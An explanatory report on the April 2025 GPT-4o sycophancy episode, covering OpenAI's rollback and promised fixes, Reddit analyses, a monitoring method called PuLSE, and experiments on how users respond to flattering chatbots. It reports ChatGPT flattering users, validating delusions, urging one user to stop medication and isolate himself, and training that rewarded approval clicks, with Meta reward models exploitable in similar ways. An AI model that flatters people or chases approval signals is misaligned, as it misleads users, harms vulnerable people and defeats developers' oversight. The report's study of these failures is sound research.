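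Almost everything known about the internal decisions comes from OpenAI or people who worked there. The company had an interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake, promptly corrected. Its most damaging admissions, that it had no sycophancy test and overrode its testers, are easier to believe because they do not serve that interest. Employees may also have their own motives, since a tester who recalls doubting HH looks wise in retrospect, but OpenAI's post independently confirms that some testers had doubts.

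The sources provide less evidence about intent. Lambert reported that respected people in AI believed OpenAI had deliberately made the model flatter users and withdrew it only because of the reaction. He disagreed, partly because people who train model behaviour at several laboratories had told him they were not thinking about user retention. The evidence about return visits weakens this defence but does not refute it. If flattery brings users back and a company picks the version to which users return most, it could end up with a flattering model without anyone wanting one.

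Commentators also disagree about how serious the failure was. John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that OpenAI had disclosed too little for outsiders to know whether this was a minor slip in deployment or a "five alarm fire". Mowshowitz thought the evidence about the release decision was enough to call it close to a five alarm fire, but agreed that much less was known about how training had produced the behaviour. More records may emerge, since investigators demanded information from OpenAI in June 2026 about sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

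Even with complete records, this would be a single, unrepresentative case, well known because the flattery was so obvious. An update that made a model slightly more agreeable might lead to no complaints, rollback or public explanation, so nobody could include it in an estimate of the usual delay. The April episode shows that a developer can withdraw a sycophantic model within days of a public reaction, but not how often that happens.

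### What OpenAI restored

How much the rollback achieved depends on which model replaced HH. OpenAI's posts refer only to a "previous" or "earlier" version with more balanced responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, released in late March, and report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a November 2024 version, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, without giving a source.

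The release notes support the *Times* account. OpenAI listed updates to GPT-4o on 20 November 2024 and on 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025. On 29 April it announced that it had reverted "the most recent update", which would leave the 27 March version in place. Returning to the November version would also have undone the January and March updates, including the gains that OpenAI reportedly wanted to keep.

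The November date may reflect a difference in naming. OpenAI made the March update available to software developers under a general label and promised a dated version in the following weeks. If that version had not yet appeared, the November model would have been the latest with a date in its name, and a reporter could easily have mistaken it for the previous version in ChatGPT. This explanation is a guess, but GG is the better-supported answer even without it.

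The restored model probably did not behave exactly as it had in March. The GPT-5 System Card reports that OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o model that stayed in production. Users would then have had the March model with new instructions, which might have made it somewhat less flattering than it had been in early April.

The 27 March version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored, may not have been balanced either. While OpenAI was still working on repairs, Altman wrote in a post quoted by Engadget that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". If "couple" means two, and the release notes are complete, he was referring to the updates of 27 March and 25 April. In that case, OpenAI replaced one version that its chief executive considered too sycophantic with another. But Altman may have been speaking loosely, and his remark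 doesn't show how much worse the April version was than the March one.

Neither of OpenAI's explanations includes a sycophancy score for HH or GG, so readers cannot tell how much of the problem each update caused or how much of it the rollback corrected. After the rollback, GPT-4o may still have been considerably more sycophantic than the January 2025 version.

The delay also depends on the choice of baseline. GPT-4o remained the default model until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI began to replace it with GPT-5. If GG was the restored version and no unlisted update replaced it, ChatGPT used it by default for 28 days before the April rollout and for 100 days after the rollback, compared with about five days for HH. If the excessive flattery began on 27 March, the delay until the default model changed was 133 days rather than five. The public reaction led OpenAI to quickly withdraw the version that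 people found ridiculous, but a version that may have had a milder form of the same fault stayed in use for months.

On 29 April, Altman wrote that OpenAI was working on "additional fixes to model personality" and would share more in the coming days, Neowin reported. The company listed only one later change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 arrived. On 12 May, it altered the system instructions to make image generation more reliable. OpenAI may have made other changes without listing them, since it admitted that its notes on the April update had contained too little information.

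### The promised changes

OpenAI's two posts included a long list of commitments. Most of them respond to a particular failure in April.

| What OpenAI promised | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|
| To approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to block the launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality even when A/B results look good | A fault in personality had no formal power to stop a release. |
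| To add sycophancy tests to the release process | No launch test measured sycophancy. |
| To give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight | Good metrics prevailed over the testers' doubts. |
| To let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase and comment on them directly | The A/B test produced ratings and usage figures but little explanation. |
| To improve its other tests and A/B experiments, and to check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI did not test for it before launch. |
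| To announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | OpenAI did not announce the update proactively and described the changes too briefly. |
| To give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction | Training relied too heavily on immediate reactions. |
| To offer several default personalities and ways to adjust replies during a conversation | A single personality had to suit 500 million weekly users. |

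OpenAI also promised to refine its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, to add more safeguards for honesty, and to look for ways to include broader public feedback in decisions about default behaviour.

The commitment to block launches is the most important of these, because it addresses the decision that let HH through. It would allow OpenAI to stop a release based on testers' impressions, before users complained. But OpenAI still decides whether a concern is serious enough to block a launch, under the same commercial pressure as before.

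The list does not include a promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. Mowshowitz regarded this as the main omission and wanted OpenAI to use such feedback only to assess models. He also quoted Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI argued that the signal was worth keeping because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could keep only the negative clicks, but this would not fully solve the problem, because users can also click thumbs-down on a correction they do not want to hear.

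Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction has a similar limitation. It would help when people who first enjoyed the flattery later tired of it or discovered that it had misled them. But many never discover this, and HH did well on return visits as well as on immediate ratings. A measure taken over months might still favour a model that people had become attached to.

Outsiders could verify little of this at first. At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its repairs, without technical details, and had not arranged an independent check. Firmer evidence on testing came in August, when OpenAI published the results of a sycophancy evaluation for GPT-5. The company had also gone beyond its promise to test for sycophancy by penalising it in training, where it scored the model's responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used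 the scores as a reward signal. It did not say whether it had stopped rewarding thumbs-up clicks.

OpenAI has announced limitations for some updates but not others. In its entry for a June 2025 voice update, it warned of occasional drops in audio quality and unexpected changes in tone. But when it changed the conversational style of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.3 Instant in March, it described the improvements in its entries and listed no limitations.

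## What users and journalists noticed, and when

OpenAI's five-day delay in April 2025 is counted from the release of a single update. By then people had been posting about ChatGPT for more than two years, and the company's leaders had received some very odd emails. If those messages already showed signs of trouble, the company took longer than five days to notice.

### Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

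The longest public record is r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum created the day after ChatGPT launched. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users from December 2022 to November 2025. It excluded deleted posts, moderators' posts, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments.

The team used software to find topics in the posts rather than choosing them in advance. The software first turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned 128 recurring features and described each post with up to four of them. A language model named each feature, for example "login problems". The researchers dropped 42 features that were too generic or rare, or that concerned images and product releases. They then had the language model label every post for the remaining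 86.

They calculated each topic's share of each day's posts, averaged over 30 days, and fitted a line that could change slope only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. They repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept a slope change only if it appeared in at least half.

Posts about programming, homework and basic access declined as ChatGPT became an ordinary product. But posts about using it for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, and posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upward on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The two trends mostly involved different people. Of 2,253 therapy posts and 2,926 companionship posts, only 364 were about both.

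The timing suggests that GPT-4o contributed to the rise, but Dai and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. They note that OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT's memory feature a month earlier. The fitted lines could bend only on the twelve listed dates, so a rise that began in April 2024 could easily have been assigned the May date.

Emotional engagement is also different from sycophancy. People can become attached to a chatbot that gives honest advice, or receive absurd praise from one without feeling attached. None of the 128 features is named for flattery or excessive agreement. The method would probably have missed the April outburst even if one were, because averaging over 30 days flattens a spike in complaints that lasts less than a week. The study therefore shows when more people began to write about relying on ChatGPT emotionally, which made false validation more dangerous, but not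 when the model began to flatter them.

### An alarm in October 2024

Dai and colleagues also asked whether someone reading the forum at the time could have noticed the change. Their monitoring method, PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), works like a gambler who bets every day that a topic has become more common. The gambler's money, W, starts at 1 and changes each day:

W(new) = W(old) × (1 + λ × (x − m))

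x is the share of the day's posts that touch on the topic, m is 1.05 times the topic's earlier average, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, which the program adjusts as it goes. PuLSE raises an alert when W passes 10. If the topic has not grown by more than 5%, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that W ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, however long the test runs. To follow several topics without causing more false alarms, PuLSE uses a higher threshold, such as 30 for three topics or 640 for 64 topics.

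When the team started the test on the day of GPT-4o's launch and followed only therapy posts, the alert came on 20 October 2024, 160 days later. With three topics it came on 29 October, and with 64 topics on 16 December. The test is slow because the topic is small. For example, if x exceeds m by 1.5 percentage points, W can grow by at most 1.5% a day, and at that rate it takes about 155 days to increase tenfold.

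An alert on any of these dates would have come four to six months before the public row over GPT-4o in April 2025. But the researchers chose the therapy topic knowing it would later matter. An alert about posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have come at about the same time, and they concede that perhaps nobody would have thought it important. The result also depended on how well the software had learned the topic. With features learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, the therapy test never raised an alert. With features from September 2023, the closest topic was medical and psychological advice, and its alerts came between November 2024 and May 2025.

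Even a well-timed alert could reasonably have looked like good news to a product manager in October 2024. Among posts that concerned therapy but not companionship, about 20% also described ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Only 1.0% mentioned a recent drop in quality, compared with 3.0% of all posts.

OpenAI had also written about emotional reliance, in a short section of the GPT-4o safety document it published in August 2024. That autumn, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this does not show that heavy use caused them. OpenAI released the results in March 2025. The company would have learned from a PuLSE alert that a concern it was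 already studying was growing, and outsiders would have learned considerably more.

### How users spot flattery and live with it

Users who recognise flattery have devised their own tests for it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from r/ChatGPT, found by searching for 73 keywords. They all date from July to December 2025, after the rollback had made sycophancy a familiar complaint, so they show how people detect flattery but not when they first began to notice it.

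The easiest sign of sycophancy to notice is wording, such as an opening that calls a routine question "Beautiful" or "Perfect". Some users test the chatbot with something they already know. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others put the same question to Claude, Gemini or a search engine, or ask the chatbot twice with different wording to see whether the answer changes to suit them.

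These tests work best for people who suspect a problem and know enough to check the answer. Comparisons from memory are less reliable. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that versions after May became too agreeable, which is almost the reverse of OpenAI's account of its April update.

Many users who noticed the flattery tried to fix it themselves. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom prompts or instructions, which users can save in ChatGPT's settings. Some people told the chatbot to challenge faulty reasoning or act as a critical professional. One found that instructions beginning with "Be" worked better than those beginning with "You are". Another stopped revealing which answer they hoped for. They would ask for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, for example, rather than say they felt unwell after eating one and ask whether it was an allergen.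 Some users learned to skip the compliments, and others moved to a competitor.

A user who works around sycophancy is neither leaving the product nor complaining to the company, the responses Hirschman called exit and voice. The user keeps coming back, so return visits stay high, and may click thumbs-up more often because the replies are better. The default model stays the same for everyone else, and the people best at spotting the fault lose their main reason to complain about it. When they do describe their solution in public, they are usually advising other users rather than asking OpenAI for a change. OpenAI encourages such workarounds by recommending custom instructions and personality settings as a remedy for sycophancy. A developer could recover some of the lost information by counting how many saved instructions ask for less praise.

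Some users don't want ChatGPT's sycophancy fixed. People dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem wrote that its validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a mental health crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives. One commenter compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement. The comparison only partly fits, because a therapist can accept a person without endorsing every belief or plan. In Axios' *AI sycophancy*, the education researcher Julia Freeland Fisher says the demand for flattery is unsurprising when people constantly risk being judged online.

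The researchers estimated that 9.96% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% expressed serious concern. These figures are too rough to show that opinion was evenly divided, because the team counted words from fixed lists, a method that can misclassify sarcasm, and used search terms such as "letter", "press" and "conversation", which would also match unrelated posts. The estimates do show that a developer reading the forum would have found both praise for the behaviour and complaints about it.

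### Emails that sounded like praise

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the senders believed the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to several colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails "got it on our radar".

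The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* points out that the emails sounded like positive feedback. The senders were not asking OpenAI to fix anything. The company could recognise the emails as a warning only by asking why so many people were writing them, and it had little other information to compare them with. OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

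The emails came at least several weeks before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Some may have come before the 27 March version, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries date them only to the month. The April update therefore cannot explain the emails, and withdrawing it could not have removed their cause.

PuLSE would not clearly have given an earlier warning than the emails in this case. Depending on the settings, its alerts for posts about spirituality and metaphysics fall between early March and late May 2025, about when the emails and the first major press reports appeared.

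| Date | Signal | Time since GPT-4o's launch |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI's safety document discusses emotional reliance. | 3 months |
| 20 October to 16 December 2024 | PuLSE would have raised an alert about therapy posts. | 5 to 7 months |
| March 2025 | OpenAI's leaders receive the unusual emails. | 10 months |
| 25 April 2025 | Users complain publicly about flattery. | 11 months |
| May 2025 | *Rolling Stone* reports on users with delusions. | 12 months |
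| 13 June 2025 | The *New York Times* reports further cases. | 13 months |

The longest plausible delay is the one counted from GPT-4o's launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the change in ChatGPT's behaviour to a series of updates in early 2025. If they are right, the March emails were a fairly prompt signal, and the company's difficulty was in interpreting them.

### What reporters found

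Some of the complaints in April 2025 had already described dangerous replies, such as the one to the user who had stopped taking medication. But many of the examples people shared were single replies, which did not show what happened to someone who believed such replies for weeks.

In May, *Rolling Stone* published a report by Miles Klee, which Tangermann summarised in *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*. Partners and relatives of ChatGPT users had been writing on Reddit that their loved ones believed the chatbot had chosen them for a sacred mission or given them secret knowledge. One woman said her marriage had ended after her husband became absorbed in conversations in which the chatbot called him a "spiral starchild". OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions.

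These witnesses could notice sycophancy that the user missed. The husband cried as he read the messages aloud, while his wife thought they were "insane". He would not have complained about sycophancy, because he believed the replies. His wife had reason to complain, but she was not the one using the product, so no thumbs-down rating or A/B test would have recorded her objection.

KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, a podcast that interviewed Klee, describes what appears to be the same case. It says that the husband first used the chatbot in about 2023 and changed within weeks. If that is right, the problem reported in May 2025 began before GPT-4o existed, and so before the update that had just drawn complaints. The reports could not show whether the problem had become more common.

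On 13 June, the *New York Times* published a story by Kashmir Hill describing further cases. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Tells Users to Alert the Media* recounts two of them. Eugene, a 42-year-old, came to believe he was living in a simulated world, and ChatGPT encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and to cut himself off from friends and family. Alexander, a 35-year-old with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, fell in love with a character the chatbot played and became convinced that OpenAI had killed her. Police shot and killed him during the crisis that followed.

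Some of the people in such conversations contacted reporters themselves. When Eugene accused ChatGPT of lying, it claimed to have manipulated him and a dozen others, and urged him to tell journalists. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* adds that the chatbot repeatedly recommended Hill by name, describing her as "empathetic" and "grounded". Many of those who wrote thought they were exposing a conspiracy, not reporting a defective product, but their messages gave reporters access to cases that ordinary complaints would have missed. Developers could not rely on this channel, because it depended on the model happening to suggest that users contact journalists.

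The *Times* story also explained why usage figures could not reveal the harm. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, said that to a company, a person slowly losing touch with reality "looks like an additional monthly user."

Commentators disagree about how far ChatGPT was responsible. Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, objected that Hill had presented plenty of evidence that the chatbot fed Eugene's delusions but none that it caused them. Nate Sharadin of the Center for AI Safety, quoted by Tangermann, likewise thought that people with existing tendencies had found a constant companion to share their delusions with. Klee told KQED that some of those affected had no diagnosis of a related condition, but a missing diagnosis does not rule out an earlier vulnerability. Gruber's objection matters much more for estimating harm than for deciding whether the model was sycophantic,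 since a chatbot that endorses an existing delusion is already validating the user beyond what the facts warrant.

Both stories came out after the rollback, when the immediate pressure on OpenAI had eased. By November 2025 the *Times* had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters could establish what had happened to these people by interviewing them and their families and reading their conversations, but not how often such crises occurred, because they looked for severe cases and heard mainly from people willing to talk.

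### The people who do not complain

Public posts come from a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. The posts that Dai and colleagues studied averaged 125 a day, or 875 a week, on every subject from billing to poetry. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so that is fewer than two posts a week per million users. Most people who posted did so only once. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people tend to post about what seems new or stirs strong feelings. A 2025 analysis of ChatGPT usage, which Dai and colleagues cite, classed only 1.9% of messages as companionship or social and emotional issues, so Reddit is a poor guide to how people use the chatbot.

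A small and skewed sample can still reveal a change if the skew stays about the same. If Reddit users always post about therapy twice as often as their use of it would justify, a doubling of therapy posts still suggests a doubling of use. With sycophancy, the skew is likely to change, because after the April episode people knew what to look for and had a word for it. They would complain more even if the model hadn't changed.

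The chance that a user complains depends on the kind of flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that crude praise and subtle validation each affect a million users. If half of them notice the crude praise, half of those who notice dislike it, and one in a thousand of those who dislike it posts a complaint, there will be 250 complaints. If only one in 50 notices the subtle validation and the other proportions are the same, there will be 10. Two equally common faults can therefore look very different to a company that counts complaints.

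People fully persuaded by the flattery are the extreme case, and may even thank the company for it. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) describes an analysis of 43 cases of delusion involving AI and cautions that it is hard to know who might hold such beliefs. Relatives can sometimes tell, but a person who lives alone or has broken off contact may have no one to raise the alarm.

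Developers can partly avoid this problem by examining a sample of conversations, including those of users who never post or click. OpenAI did so after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some of these users would have been ill without the chatbot, so the figures do not measure how many people it harmed. They also describe a period after the default model had changed. Still, the group is thousands of times larger than the one reporters had been able to find.

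## Do users penalise flattery? Experiments and product data

The people who emailed OpenAI's leaders in March 2025 liked what ChatGPT was telling them. If most users also like sycophantic replies, public pressure will rarely correct even the flattery that people notice. Experiments can test this better than forum posts, because researchers can randomly assign people to a more or less sycophantic chatbot and ask whether they would use it again.

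### Advice about personal conflicts

The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two such experiments. *Science* published a longer version under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 participants.

The team first measured how often 11 models side with users, using 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of the forum disputes and endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

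The human rate for the forum disputes is zero only because the team selected posts that had received an unfavourable verdict, and many individual readers would have disagreed with some of those verdicts. For the other two sets, the team counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved of the action. For the median model, this left 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. Other ways of counting gave the same pattern. The GPT-4o results are for the November 2024 version, which came months before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

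In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of four forum disputes. Some read GPT-4o's actual reply, which told them they were not in the wrong, and others read a rewritten reply that agreed with the forum. The second experiment, with 801 people, also varied whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

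After the live discussions, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who used the critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a sycophantic one.

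Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In written comments, people described it as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. A warm, informal tone made no significant difference to how far the replies changed people's view of the dispute, so making a chatbot sound less gushing without changing its verdicts would probably not reduce this harm.

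The comparison makes the preference hard to interpret. In the live discussions, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The sycophantic chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models do. Participants may therefore have preferred it because the alternative was unfair. Some participants were probably right about their own conflicts, in which case they were not wrong to be less willing to apologise. The experiments also had no group that considered the dispute without advice, so they cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of condemnation.

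Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. Their results are good evidence that users prefer the usual amount of validation to blanket criticism, but they do not show that users would like even more validation.

### More sycophancy than usual

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested a stronger treatment. The two economists recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30, including sharing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and choosing how much tedious work to do for pay. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first discussed the choice with a chatbot for about three minutes.

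Participants used both an ordinary and a more sycophantic version of the chatbot, without knowing how they differed. The ordinary version's prompt imitated the style of products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. About 62% of the considerations that the ordinary version raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

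They liked the more sycophantic version slightly less, rating it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. After each conversation, they chose whether to have the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision, knowing that the researchers would carry out a few of these choices. About 65% chose the same one, and the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. The evidence for this last difference is weak, as it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

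These penalties are small, and improvements in the model could easily mask them. Conlon and Schwardmann ran half the conversations on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2, which participants rated 0.18 points more useful. If the two effects add, introducing the newer model and the extra sycophancy together would still raise usefulness ratings by about 0.11 points. Developers usually test whole versions, so a test could show that users prefer an update without showing that they would have liked it more without the added sycophancy.

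A small average difference can also hide stronger dislike among a minority of users. Suppose 90% of users rate two versions equally, while the other 10% rate the more sycophantic one two-thirds of a point lower. The average falls by only 0.07 points, as it did for usefulness, but in a product with hundreds of millions of users, tens of millions would be annoyed. An A/B test could then look harmless shortly before a public outcry. The experiment does not show whether dislike was concentrated among a minority.

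The ordinary chatbot's effects on decisions were more encouraging than many researchers expected. It gave people more arguments for their leaning than against it, yet on average it moved them away from that leaning. It narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth and reduced errors on questions with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic version, most of this benefit disappeared, and the gap stayed about as wide as it was without a chatbot. Users of that version also became more certain of their choices than users of the ordinary one.

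### Do users like a moderate dose?

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little commercial reason to curb sycophancy, because users prefer it and come back for it. Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, find little sign that users' preferences will push developers to make models more sycophantic. Both results can be correct, because the experiments compared different things.

| | Cheng and colleagues (live discussions) | Conlon and Schwardmann |
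|---|---|---|
| Subject | A real conflict in the participant's life | Choices about money, work, forecasts and games |
| Less sycophantic chatbot | Condemns the user's actions | Behaves like an ordinary commercial chatbot |
| More sycophantic chatbot | Approves about as often as commercial models | Has an extra instruction to build the user's confidence |
| Chatbots each person used | One | Both |
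| Chatbot people preferred | The more sycophantic one | The less sycophantic one, slightly |

In both experiments, people preferred the chatbot that was closer to what companies already offer. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the 54 other models they surveyed, and they suggest that existing models may be near users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. If so, users would penalise only excessive validation, and a developer that returned to the level they like would face no further pressure.

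That might be good enough for questions with a correct answer, where the ordinary chatbot reduced errors. It would be less reassuring for personal conflicts. Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to make amends after receiving the usual amount of approval than after receiving criticism.

The experiments fit the moderate-dose reading, but they locate the preferred level only roughly. Imagine a scale of sycophancy from 0 to 100, with the condemning chatbot at 10, the ordinary one at 60 and the more sycophantic one at 80. Suppose a user's rating of a chatbot at level s depends on its distance from the preferred level, b:

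rating = constant − (s − b)²

Users will prefer 60 to 10 if b, their preferred level, is above 35, the midpoint between them, and will prefer 60 to 80 if b is below 70. Any b between 35 and 70 would therefore produce both results. If b is 65, users want slightly more sycophancy than they now get. If it is 40, they want much less, and a company could win customers by offering it. Neither experiment tested a chatbot only a little less sycophantic than usual.

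The difference in subject is another possible explanation. One of the 30 decisions was how to divide training hours between two imaginary horses, and few people's pride depends on that. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend has more reason to want to be told they behaved well, and might welcome an amount of flattery that they would find tiresome on other subjects. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects that involve a person's identity or ego.

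Participants may also have objected to the more sycophantic chatbot's one-sided account of each decision, rather than to its flattery. Those who wanted help would have had good reason to rate it lower. Praise and agreement may have different effects too. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased trust. If that result holds more widely, users would dislike effusive praise but still favour a chatbot that agrees with them without it.

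OpenAI's April A/B test is harder to reconcile with the moderate-dose reading, since users preferred the version that the public soon ridiculed. Its other improvements may have outweighed the excessive flattery, or the flattery may have become irritating only with longer use.

A direct test would randomly assign people to at least five levels of sycophancy, from mildly critical to extravagant, while keeping the model and the factual content of its replies the same. It would cover both personal conflicts and impersonal choices, vary praise separately from agreement, and include a group that received no advice. Researchers would need to follow participants for several weeks and record who complained or switched to another chatbot, because a rating given after three minutes cannot show whether people tire of the praise.

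If the moderate-dose reading is right, ratings for both kinds of subject should rise with flattery until it reaches about today's level and then fall, with most complaints about the most extravagant flattery. If ratings kept climbing for personal conflicts, it would mean that users don't punish even excessive flattery where it probably does the most harm. If ratings peaked at a level of flattery well below today's, users would be a better check than the reading implies, because developers could please them by making models more candid.

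### Agreement that users do not notice

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users notice false agreement, using 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to fix two programs that trained a model badly. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Students spent 10 to 15 minutes on each one, with a different chatbot each time.

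Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate language model, which had the solutions, identified any misconception in the student's question and passed it to the chatbot. One chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic and tended to endorse the student's mistaken diagnosis. The other, without that instruction, usually corrected it. When a question contained no misconception, the two gave similarly accurate answers.

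Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's score with the corrective chatbot, compared with about 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% improvement was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students asked both chatbots mistaken questions at similar rates, but they relied on unhelpful advice in about 47% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the corrective one.

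The students' ratings barely reflected this. They gave the two chatbots similar scores for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, though they did think that their programs had improved more with the corrective chatbot and that it had offered more alternative ideas. In interviews, however, 17 of the 24 (71%) described no difference related to sycophancy. Twelve had noticed no difference at all, and five mentioned features such as formatting, tone or depth of explanation.

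Some students blamed themselves for the sycophantic chatbot's failures. One thought they had done worse with it because they had asked irrelevant or uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions. People who blame themselves in this way have no reason to complain to the developer, and may decide they need to write better prompts.

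With only 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings. The performance gap is probably larger than it would be between commercial chatbots, because the corrective chatbot had information drawn from the solutions. The researchers also varied agreement rather than praise, so the students might have noticed extravagant compliments even though they missed this difference. Several said that an overly agreeable tone made them distrust the chatbots they used in everyday life, and one would "rather have the chatbot be rude".

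Sycophancy did less damage to the accuracy of frequent chatbot users' beliefs about the task, but these users were no more likely to notice it. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the ordinary chatbot moved weekly AI users further from their initial leanings than it moved less frequent users. Experienced users may therefore be better protected but no more likely to warn others about sycophancy.

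### What product signals record

Companies have far more data than these experiments collected, but much of it consists of clicks and continued use. Nie and colleagues explored several such signals for Meta's social chatbots. They trained models to predict whether a reply would earn a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, both predictions largely matched Meta's main reward model on which versions of the chatbot were better, so they looked like useful, inexpensive measures of quality.

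The team nevertheless decided against training on them directly, because it found four biases that a chatbot could exploit. One was that users gave a thumbs-up while saying goodbye at the end of a conversation. Another was that they often gave none to an early clarifying question, but did give one to the concrete answer that followed. A chatbot trained on those clicks would learn to answer at length instead of asking. This could encourage sycophancy as well as verbosity, since a good adviser often needs to ask what the user has left out before endorsing a plan.

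Rates of positive and negative feedback also differed between activities such as romantic role play and making images, so a reward model could predict feedback from the activity alone, regardless of the reply's quality. The reward models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed in earlier messages, so a poor reply to a happy user could score higher than a good reply to an unhappy one.

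Meta's twelfth version showed the danger of optimising too hard against a reward model. On users' conversations, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. On conversations from internal testing, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, after rising by 18.2% with the eleventh version. The twelfth version also used emoji heavily, which the team later corrected.

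This is the closest Meta's data comes to showing users rejecting an excess, but it only weakly supports the moderate-dose reading. Emojis are not sycophancy, their use had already risen sharply in the successful eleventh version, and other features of the model also changed. The case does show that optimising more for predicted approval can produce a chatbot that people use less, so even a company that cares only about engagement has a reason for restraint.

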